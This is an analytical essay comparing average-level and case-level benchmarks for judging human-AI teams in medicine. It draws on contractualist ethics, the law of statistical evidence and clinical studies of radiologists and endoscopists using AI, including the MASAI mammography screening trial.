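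In one study, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. Asking the AI to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation for the survey experiments to −0.34. Combining the human and AI predictions then gave an average squared error 6.5% below that of the best estimates from the human forecasts alone. On the forecasting questions, the same request lowered the correlation only to 0.50, and combining the predictions reduced the error by less than 1%.

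In their 2026 paper on when teams can outperform individuals, Guo and colleagues propose a different correlation threshold, above which no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members, they put the threshold close to the members' accuracy, but this holds only when both do little better than guessing. At 80% accuracy, their formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach, although the paper's explanation uses 0.8. The formula is therefore of little use to a hospital with competent doctors and good software.

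### One patient's risk

A hospital might try to get closer to a guarantee for each case by estimating each patient's risk of a bad decision. These estimates can change a great deal if the hospital refits the model on a different sample of records, even when both samples come from that hospital.

Suppose a patient's true risk is 20% and the model's estimate effectively depends on 50 similar patients. In 95% of refits, between 5 and 15 of those 50 will have had a bad decision, so the estimate will lie between 10% and 30%. If the hospital asks for a second opinion whenever the estimated risk is 15% or more, this patient will not get one in about a fifth of refits. The average estimated risk across 5,000 patients would move by only about one percentage point in either direction.

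Two versions of a model can have the same overall accuracy and calibration and still give the same patient different estimates. A hospital can check for this by refitting the model many times on random samples of its records and measuring how much each patient's estimate varies. A small spread is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the estimate is right, because every version may lack the same important information.

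### How many cases without a failure are enough

Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate even across all patients. If the true failure rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 cases, so a hospital needs about that many consecutive cases without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

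If no failures occur in a set of cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial with 300 patients and no counterfactual harm is therefore compatible with a harm rate of up to 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

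Each guarantee has to meet the sample-size requirement separately. A hospital that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten groups needs about 3,000 failure-free cases from every group, or 30,000 in total if the groups don't overlap. It also needs to know the correct answer for every case, and it may have to start counting again after a major software update.

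## Arguments for each standard and how to choose

A hospital can use statistics to find out what it is able to promise its patients, but deciding what it owes them is a moral question. Many of the philosophers and lawyers who have argued about that question were thinking of vaccines, mines and taxis rather than AI.

The argument for a case-level standard has four premises:

1. A wrong decision falls on one identifiable person.
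2. The damage is serious and hard to reverse.
3. A better prediction was at hand.
4. Failing to use it needs a justification, and good results for other people don't provide one.

When a radiologist dismisses an alert on a woman's scan and the alert turns out to be right, the hospital can tell her that the screening programme finds more cancers than it used to. But that doesn't explain why the radiologist overruled the alert.

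### Identified and statistical people

When the hospital introduced the software, it knew that the new arrangement would miss some women's cancers, but not whose. We learn whom an error hurt only once her cancer appears. Philosophers call lives "identified" if we know who will die without help, and "statistical" if we know only that someone will. Many people care more about saving identified lives, and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

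Much of this dispute takes place within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if we can justify it to every person it affects. Contractualists deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. They would save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache.

The theory is less clear about risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed an answer, which Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and attacks. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors use one of these vaccines:

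| Vaccine | Result for the million children |
|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose names the doctors know will die |

"Ex post" contractualists look at the outcome and ask who has the strongest complaint. They would choose vaccine 1, because vaccines 2 and 3 are both practically certain to leave some child dead. Frick's "ex ante" version discounts each complaint by the chance that the harm will happen. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, vaccine 1 gives each child an expected 8 and vaccine 2 gives each child 9.99. Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1 because it is in every child's interest at the time the doctors choose. He rejects vaccine 3 because it offers the 1,000 named children nothing.

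On Frick's view, a good average can sometimes justify an error to the person who suffers it. If a hospital can't predict which patients its errors will affect, it can tell a patient harmed by one that its methods gave her the best chance anyone could offer at the time. It can't say that to patients scanned by one old machine if it knows that most of the errors affect them.

Rüger's objection starts from a small change to vaccine 3. Doctors have identified 1,000 children whom the vaccine can't save, but a computer failure has erased their names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has the same 0.1% risk as with vaccine 2. The ex ante view therefore has to permit this vaccine, although 1,000 children are as certain to die as before.

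He then imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose between shooting the ordinary box, which kills the hostage inside, and shooting all the others, which disfigures 25 people and leaves each at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists tell you to protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 with the single shot and 9.52 with the 25 shots, so the ex ante view permits the single shot, and one person dies to spare the others a much smaller harm. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference.

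Failures of software can resemble the case of the lost names. The old scanner may already determine which patients the software will get wrong, even though nobody has checked. If ignorance makes a policy easier to justify, the hospital has a reason not to check. Rüger reports a partial answer from Frick. In a similar case, where a very expensive test could identify the doomed children, Frick would justify the vaccine by arguing that there are reasonable limits on what anyone should spend to find out. That justification doesn't apply to a hospital that could compare error rates by scanner in an afternoon.

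*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. On that view, the patients with the old scanner would presumably have a strong complaint whether or not anyone had noticed the pattern.

According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the ex post view makes the risks of most public policies hard to justify, while a fully ex ante view is hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Every way of reading mammograms, with or without AI, will miss some cancers, so one woman's missed cancer can't rule out an arrangement by itself. Her complaint has to be weighed against those of the women whose cancers the alternative would have missed.

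### Errors that can't be undone

Some kinds of error do more serious and lasting damage than others. A needless recall after breast screening causes some worry and a second visit, but further tests can correct it. A missed cancer may grow for a year or more before anyone notices it. A hospital could therefore reasonably judge needless recalls by their average rate and examine missed cancers one by one.

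The law sometimes makes a similar distinction. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) cites a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences. Because the death penalty is so serious and irrevocable, the Court required sentencers to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime, but mandatory minimum sentences for lesser crimes remained.

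But high stakes also strengthen the argument for averages. If every error is fatal, a hospital needs a strong reason to accept 70 errors instead of 60, because ten more people die. High stakes alone are therefore not enough to choose between the standards.

Irreversibility also limits what the hospital can do for the patient afterwards, because no payment fully makes up for a cancer found too late. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. A hospital may have been right to adopt a system that gave everyone the best odds and still owe something to the patients it failed. It can defend the policy by its average results and compensate those patients case by case.

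### Was a better prediction at hand?

The case-level benchmark requires a better prediction to have been "at hand" only in the sense that somebody had made it. The moral argument also requires that there was good reason to follow it, since it makes little sense to blame a radiologist for ignoring a lucky guess.

Lawyers have long disagreed about what counts as a good enough reason to believe something about one person. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Thomson describes a Mrs Smith who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She knows only that it was a cab and that the town has two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab. Suppose Red Cab runs 60% of the town's cabs. A civil court needs only to find it more likely than not that Red Cab was responsible, and 60% meets that standard. Yet many people think Mrs Smith shouldn't win on this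 evidence alone.

Thomson's explanation is that the evidence isn't individualized. If a witness had seen a red cab, the cab's colour would have helped to cause the testimony, whereas the company's share of the market has no such connection with the accident. Thomson thinks individualized evidence gives a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict isn't correct by luck. Making an allegation more probable can't be the whole advantage, because, according to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, individualized evidence may raise the probability only slightly, while a statistic can be very strong.

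On another account, associated with the philosopher David Enoch, the trouble is that the statistic isn't sensitive to the truth. Red Cab would still have had a 60% share if a green cab had caused the crash.

A radiologist may have both kinds of reason for following the software on a woman's scan. One is that the software was right in 60% of past disagreements, a figure that would be the same whether or not this woman had cancer. The other is that it marked a region of her scan, which it probably would not have done if the tissue there had looked normal. This second reason is closer to a witness's testimony, though the difference is one of degree, because the software learned what suspicious tissue looks like from other women's scans.

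Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether bare statistics are too weak to support a verdict. Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied to Thomson that her main argument was unconvincing, though he was far from sure that she was wrong. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a civil judgment or even a criminal conviction. Courts already accept it in some cases, such as lawsuits over illnesses that people blame on harmful substances (*Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, 2025).

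A court that finds Mrs Smith's evidence too weak can rule against her and leave things as they were, but a radiologist who finds the evidence too weak still has to recall the woman or send her home. Suppose the software is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the hospital has no other clue. Following the software gives 40 wrong decisions, while keeping the radiologist's reading, on the grounds that the 60% isn't evidence about the particular woman, gives 60. The demand for individualized evidence makes more sense as a reason to gather it, for instance with another test, than as a reason to ignore the statistics when no test is possible.

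### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan describe how a decision might be justified in a single case. They argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, so a decision-maker shouldn't assume a rule suits someone just because it is accurate overall. The decision-maker should consider how much harm the decision could do, how much of the relevant information about the person the rule takes into account, and how uncertain the result remains. The more harm a decision could do, the more certain the decision-maker has to be before making it.

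More information about a person doesn't always bring more certainty, since each added feature leaves fewer similar past patients to learn from.

Some uncertainty remains no matter how much anyone knows. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding, when a person is born, whether to imprison him for life because he might one day commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth would leave far too much uncertainty to justify imprisoning him.

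The right that Cen and Raghavan describe differs from both benchmarks because it isn't about errors. A careful decision can respect it and still turn out wrong, and a court that sentenced people by coin toss would violate it even when the sentence was right. People can therefore invoke the right without proving a mistake, which helps a defendant in jail who has no way to show that he would have come back for trial. By contrast, a team that chose between two predictions by coin toss could be lucky and have no shortfall. So Cen and Raghavan's argument supports careful attention to each case, but not scoring a team against whichever prediction turned out best.

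The right to be an exception is easier to apply to punishment than to diagnosis. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option when there is too much uncertainty. A judge can usually tell which sentence is harsher for the defendant, but a doctor who is unsure whether a lump is cancer may harm the patient by operating or by waiting.

A patient can also be an exception to a doctor's habits. Cen and Raghavan accept that people rely on rules and averages too, but they think a widely used algorithm makes more patterned mistakes. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 20%, even though the average error rate is the same in both cases.

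Cen and Raghavan also allow for other people's interests. They suggest a procedure in which someone first shows that a decision gave too little weight to harm, personal circumstances or uncertainty. The decision-maker can answer that a better procedure would require too many resources or harm others disproportionately. The person can then propose an alternative without those drawbacks.

### The case for averages

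Defenders of averages argue that a hospital can only choose a general policy, because nobody knows in advance which prediction will be better on the next disputed scan. The policy with the lowest expected loss will do the least damage overall, provided that the loss reflects how bad each error is. A patient who didn't yet know what her scan would show would have good reason to choose the same policy.

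Sometimes the hospital does have a clue, such as an old scanner whose images the software reads badly. Supporters of both standards should then agree to use it, because doing so reduces both the average loss and the number of shortfalls.

They disagree more when care for one patient takes resources from others. In another of Frick's examples, which Rüger also discusses, a miner, Jones, is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers and cut each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a claim as someone facing certain death. But if 1,000 miners worked there, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that at some number we should let Jones die, and that his theory can't justify this without another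 moral principle.

A hospital faces a milder version of this choice when it decides whether to have a third radiologist read every disputed scan. The extra reading may help the woman whose scan is in dispute, but it takes time that the radiologist could spend on women still waiting for a first reading. The average loss should include the effects on those women, which a record of shortfalls on completed cases would miss.

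Ferrario and colleagues give average results a more modest role. They treat a team's past successes as evidence that its way of working is reliable, alongside evidence such as stable performance after software updates. Such evidence can make it reasonable for a patient to accept the team's conclusion before anyone knows whether it is right. But they call the process reliable, not any single use of it. A good record may justify the woman's trust in the screening programme without showing that her radiologist had a good reason to dismiss the alert.

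### Two teams and the people they make worse off

"Doing the least damage" can mean making the fewest errors or making the fewest people worse off than they would otherwise have been. These can differ, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases shows. A clinician alone gets 100 wrong and an AI system alone gets 80 wrong, including 20 that both get wrong. The hospital can organise their work in two ways, called Team A and Team B.

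| Kind of case | Number of cases | Team A's errors | Team B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 70 |

With a loss of 1 for every error, Team A scores +0.02 on the average-level benchmark and Team B scores +0.01. On the case-level benchmark, Team A scores −0.04 and Team B scores −0.05. Team A leads by 0.01 on both because the members and the cases are the same.

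The ranking reverses if the standard is counterfactual harm, meaning wrong decisions that the clinician alone would have got right. Compared with the clinician alone, Team A prevents wrong decisions for 80 patients but causes them for 40, while Team B prevents them for 30 and causes none.

Richens and colleagues propose weighing the two effects by multiplying harm by 1 + λ and subtracting the result from benefit, where λ measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. Team A's score is 80 − 40(1 + λ) and Team B's is 30, so Team A is better only if λ is below 0.25. A hospital should therefore choose Team B if it considers causing one error worse than failing to prevent 1.25 errors.

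Switching from the average-level to the case-level benchmark can't produce this reversal, because both benchmarks treat missing a chance to help a patient with AI and harming a patient because of AI as equally serious failures. To prefer Team B, a hospital has to weigh the two failures differently, in line with the medical maxim "first, do no harm".

Neither version of contractualism provides that difference by itself. If nobody knows who will be affected, each patient has a 6% risk of a wrong decision with Team A and a 7% risk with Team B, so the ex ante view favours Team A. On the ex post view, 40 patients would have done better with Team B and 50 with Team A. If all the errors are equally serious, the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such ties, which again favours Team A.

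The number of people made worse off also depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default, which might be a placebo for a new drug or standard practice in a negligence case. Suppose the hospital already lets the AI decide alone and is considering adding a clinician. Compared with the AI alone, Team A rescues 20 patients and harms none, while Team B rescues 60 and harms 50. The hospital that worries most about causing harm would now choose Team A.

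For a hospital whose clinicians work alone today, Team B has an obvious appeal because it has no harmed patients, but it makes ten more wrong decisions than Team A. If the errors are equally serious and nobody can predict where they will fall, a patient has more reason to want Team A. The hospital should still report Team A's 40 harmed patients separately, because the total of 60 doesn't show them and they may have something in common that the hospital could correct.

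### Questions that decide a workflow

A hospital, court or public office can narrow the choice by asking whether it has more than one prediction available when it decides. On scans that the German screening software left unclassified, the radiologist had no second opinion. Some clinicians see the AI's answer before they form their own, so nobody knows what they would have decided alone. A prediction that arrives after the patient has gone home comes too late to use. Where there is only one usable prediction, the case-level benchmark adds nothing, and the organisation should look at average loss and at whether it could obtain a second opinion.

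If there are two predictions, the choice next depends on whether someone can correct an error before it does damage. Someone must first notice the error, which is much more likely after a needless recall than after a missed cancer. Where correction is quick and likely, an average that includes the burden of correction is probably enough. Otherwise, the organisation should count shortfalls and counterfactual harm separately and examine the individual cases.

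Errors may be spread thinly over everyone or concentrated on a few people. Suppose the 40 patients harmed by Team A are all among 100 people whose images came from an old scanner, and all the other errors are spread evenly. The risks are then very different:

| Patients | Risk of a wrong decision with Team A | Risk with Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with the old scanner | 42% | 7% |
| 900 others | 2% | 7% |

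Team A still makes fewer errors in total, but the hospital can no longer tell the first 100 patients that it gave them the best odds. Choosing Team A raises their risk by 35 percentage points, while choosing Team B raises everyone else's by only 5, so the ex ante view now favours Team B. The hospital would do best to use Team B's method for the old scanner and Team A's for the rest, which would lead to about 25 errors, fewer than either team makes alone. Before relying on an average, an organisation should look for such groups, and for people who repeatedly face the same faulty system.

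The organisation also has to ask whether it will ever learn the truth about its cases. If it never does, it can't calculate either benchmark. High agreement between the person and the AI is no substitute, since both may make the same mistakes. The organisation can still ask Cen and Raghavan's questions about harm, information and uncertainty, because they don't depend on the outcome. If it learns the truth only after some decisions, it needs to know whether those cases resemble the rest. If it learns the truth years later, as can happen in screening, the software may have changed by then.

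Finally, the average-level benchmark works well when the realistic alternative is to rely on one fixed component, as when a health service must either keep its second reader or replace that reader with software. A clinic that will have both a doctor's opinion and the AI's on every patient has to decide which to follow when they disagree. For that clinic, the shortfalls show how much it loses through its current way of choosing. If it is considering introducing the AI for the first time, it also needs to know how many patients would have been better off with the doctor alone.

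## Medical diagnosis

Campagner and colleagues give enough detail to calculate both scores for the seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), spinal X-rays and four kinds of endoscopy, in which a camera films the inside of the gut. The endoscopy studies covered possible bleeding, inflammation filmed by a swallowed capsule, ulcerative colitis, and colorectal lesions (abnormal tissue in the colon or rectum).

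### Eight reliance patterns

Campagner and colleagues describe each decision with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The digits stand for the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |
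| 101 | The clinician kept a right diagnosis against a wrong AI | 202 | 954 |
| 011 | The clinician switched from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's right one | 46 | 827 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The clinician kept a wrong diagnosis against a right AI | 238 | 251 |
| 100 | The clinician dropped a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one | 21 | 540 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
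| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |

The case-level score is the share of right final decisions minus the share of cases where the clinician or the AI was right at first. The patterns 011, 101 and 111 count towards both shares and cancel out, which leaves

case-level score = 001 − 010 − 100 − 110

where each code stands for the share of cases with that pattern. For the MRI study, this is (1 − 238 − 21 − 11)/1,548, or −17.4 percentage points.

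The average-level score can also be calculated from the patterns. In the MRI study, the AI alone did better than the clinicians alone. The team was right where the AI was wrong in 203 decisions (patterns 001 and 101) and wrong where the AI was right in 249 (010 and 110), so it scored 3.0 points below the AI. Compared with the clinicians alone, the team gained 47 correct decisions and lost 32.

The next table gives the results for all seven studies, calculated from Campagner and colleagues' counts. The first four columns of figures are percentages of cases, and the scores are in percentage points.

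| Study | Clinicians right | AI right | Team right | At least one right at first | Average-level score | Case-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 94.6 | −3.0 | −17.4 |
| ECG | 59.3 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 79.9 | −3.6 | −13.5 |
| Spinal X-ray | 78.8 | 77.8 | 88.2 | 95.1 | +9.4 | −6.9 |
| Bleeding endoscopy | 73.0 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 92.9 | −5.6 | −15.0 |
| Capsule endoscopy | 77.7 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 89.7 | −0.5 | −9.3 |
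| Colitis endoscopy | 82.6 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | +1.6 | −10.4 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 76.9 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 87.0 | +3.4 | −6.8 |

Clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies. They outperformed the AI alone in only three, and they never reached the case-level benchmark. One AI system for reading ECGs raised clinicians' accuracy by seven points, but the AI alone would have scored nearly four points higher than clinicians using it. A hospital could therefore call that system a success or a failure, depending on the comparison it used. Some of the shortfall from the case-level benchmark was probably unavoidable, since the benchmark also counts answers that were correct by luck.

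The three teams that passed the average-level test also had the most counterfactual harm, meaning decisions where the clinician's first diagnosis was right and the final decision was wrong (patterns 100 and 110). This happened in 7.3% of the spinal X-ray decisions, 6.7% of the colorectal ones and 3.6% of the colitis ones, compared with 1.4% to 2.5% in the other four studies. Clinicians in the spinal and colorectal studies changed their first diagnosis far more often than those in the other studies, which corrected many errors and introduced some new ones.

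In the colorectal study, 1,072 decisions changed from wrong to right and 713 from right to wrong, or about 1.5 corrections for every new error. A hospital that considers causing an error more than 1.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one would reject this AI support, even though the support passes the average-level test. Some of those changes might also have happened if the clinicians had taken a second look without the AI.

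### The dominance trap

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in the four studies where the team failed the average-level test, and less accurate in the three where the team passed. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that when an AI system is clearly stronger, clinicians rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

The evidence concerns a condition called human correction, which requires that when clinicians overrule the AI, their correct decisions (101) outnumber their incorrect ones (010). The three successful studies met this condition, and the other four did not.

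The counts don't fit the explanation well. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians whose first diagnosis was right kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. The figure was about the same in the spinal X-ray study (90%) and lower in the colitis (78%) and colorectal (64%) studies. So clinicians facing a stronger AI still usually rejected its errors when their own first diagnosis was right.

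In those four studies, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the right answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right accounted for 85% of their shortfalls. This looks more like too little reliance on the AI than too much, although anchoring on a diagnosis they had already recorded may have contributed.

Human correction and success are also linked partly by definition. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is more accurate than the human and the team never overrules an answer they share, the team outperforms both members if and only if human correction holds. Clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies rarely overruled a shared answer, so the finding that human correction failed there adds little to the finding that the teams failed.

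A hospital's choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing clinicians down, for example by having them give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or by having the AI withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. These measures protect against blind acceptance. But the clinicians in all seven studies already gave their diagnosis first, and in six of the seven they lost more right answers by ignoring the AI than by following it. The paper also suggests showing clinicians how reliable the AI is on the case at hand and training them on examples of its errors, which would address both blind acceptance and the tendency to ignore good advice.

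Seven studies are also too few to separate the effect of the AI's strength from the effects of other differences between them. Both studies with a real AI passed the average-level test, but only one of the five with a simulated AI did, so clinicians may have found the real systems' advice more convincing.

Several studies used very few cases. The ECG study had 20 recordings and the spinal study had 12 X-rays, so one misleading case could affect many decisions. The published totals are also hard to match to the study descriptions. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would make 84 decisions, but the table lists 288, and the ECG total is exactly twice the number of decisions 21 readers would make on 20 recordings. Clinicians may have judged the same images under more than one condition. The counts also pool all the readers, so they don't show whether the AI helped some of them and misled others.

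### Why good advice may not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists combine an AI's advice with their own judgement. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four setups, at least two weeks apart. Because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

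The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. The best possible combination of a radiologist's probability and the AI's would have raised this to 88%.

Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but became no more accurate on average. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who would have been uncertain alone, but harmed those who would have confidently, and usually correctly, ruled the condition out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had never seen, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

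Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. One is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 on a scale where 1 is correct. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% probability, and independent evidence from the AI favours it by nine to one. The radiologist should raise the probability to 90%, but with a weight of 0.26 would raise it to only about 64%.

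Underweighting good advice only makes people improve less than they could, so it can't explain why some radiologists got worse. The model explains this with another error, which is treating the AI's opinion as independent when both the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that figure is a reason to worry because it is above the average. But a radiologist who has already seen the shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 50% may have used the same evidence as the AI, so the AI's lower figure could be a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists shown AI probabilities between 20% and 60% tended to raise their own estimates when they should have lowered them.

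The average also hides differences between radiologists. Only 48% of them improved with the AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from this experiment, across 15 kinds of finding. It measured error as the difference between a radiologist's probability and the specialists', on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6.

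Yu and colleagues couldn't predict which radiologists the AI would help from their years of experience, specialty in chest imaging or earlier use of AI, which makes it hard for a hospital to give the AI only to those who would benefit. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but not when they used separate cases. The apparent gain was due to chance, because someone who is unlucky on a case the first time will probably do better the next time, with or without help. The size of the AI's errors was a better predictor, since radiologists did worse where its probabilities were further from the truth.

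Practice may not remove these differences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines a working system for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists' agreement with the system changed over time, but differences between them persisted. A hospital that wants to know whether the AI helps a particular radiologist therefore has to measure the effect on that radiologist, using enough cases to tell a real effect from luck.

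### Sending each scan to the AI or a radiologist

If radiologists use AI advice badly, a hospital could instead use a deferral system, in which a rule assigns each case to the AI or a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule for their own data, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. It sent most patients to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer. If radiologists corrected their two errors, the rule would send many more patients to radiologists who could see the AI's answer.

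Suppose an AI system gives high-confidence results for 700 of 1,000 scans and low-confidence results for the other 300.

| | AI's errors | Radiologist's errors | Errors with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 scans where the AI is confident | 14 | 35 | 14 |
| 300 scans where the AI is unsure | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 104 | 80 | 59 |

Deferral passes the average-level test, with 21 fewer errors than the radiologist alone. It can't beat the case-level benchmark, because every final answer comes from either the radiologist or the AI. If the radiologist would have been right on 10 of the 14 scans that the AI confidently got wrong, those 10 patients suffer counterfactual harm compared with a radiologist reading every scan. Nobody will notice the harm at the time, because no radiologist looks at those scans.

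Deferral also removes the data for measuring this harm, since each patient now has only one answer. The hospital can recover some of this data by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the AI would handle alone. If they catch many of the AI's errors in one group of patients, the hospital can send that group's scans back to them. The method that Alur and colleagues tested on chest X-rays could help find such groups.

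Relying on AI might also erode clinicians' skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a disputed study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI, experienced endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study had only 19 endoscopists, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

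If clinicians' skills do fade, both benchmarks can become misleading. The case-level benchmark becomes easier to beat because unaided clinicians perform worse, and counterfactual harm becomes rarer because fewer first diagnoses are right. The team's score could then rise while patients received worse care. A hospital should therefore keep a record of how its clinicians performed before it introduced the AI and continue to compare results with it.

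### Diagnosis with language models

Language models can suggest diagnoses from a written description of a patient. Margondai and colleagues also discuss a 2025 preprint in which a system built from such models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. They warn that the cases were unusually hard, that the doctors were generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, and that the researchers had links to Microsoft, whose system they were testing.

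The preprint's headline figures compare the AI alone with doctors alone. They don't measure how well doctors would do with the AI, or how often a doctor was right when the AI was wrong. Doctors who chose between their own answer and the AI's might therefore add nothing, or they might correct all of the AI's errors.

Accuracy is an especially crude measure for advice that covers everything from minor infections to heart attacks. Suppose doctors alone make 150 errors in 1,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous, and doctors with a language model make 100 errors, of which 15 are dangerous. With the model, accuracy is five percentage points higher, but the doctors make five more dangerous errors along with 55 fewer minor ones. They are better off without the model if a dangerous error is more than 11 times as bad as a minor one.

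A trial of language-model support should therefore grade the severity of each error and record the doctor's plan before and after the advice. This would show whether the new dangerous errors came from doctors who gave up a safe plan or from doctors who were already wrong and whom the model failed to help. Better safeguards against bad advice would help in the first case, while the second calls for a better model or doctors who make better use of it.

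### Approving a screening programme

A health service considering AI for breast screening has to choose one arrangement for a whole population, so average results are the right basis for the choice, provided they cover both how well the software reads scans and what happens to the women screened.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

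Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show a benefit, because some of them might never have caused any trouble. The trial's main outcome was instead the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the results:

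| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support met the target, but only just, and the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. At the upper end of the interval, AI support would lead to about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. Fewer invasive interval cancers occurred with AI support (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present this as a descriptive result, not a tested one, so ICT&health's headline is overstated.

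A health service could reasonably approve the programme on this evidence, since it would get similar or better results with far less work for radiologists. The case-level benchmark would not help with the decision, because each woman had only one kind of screening and a comparison of readers' answers would leave out the value of the time saved.

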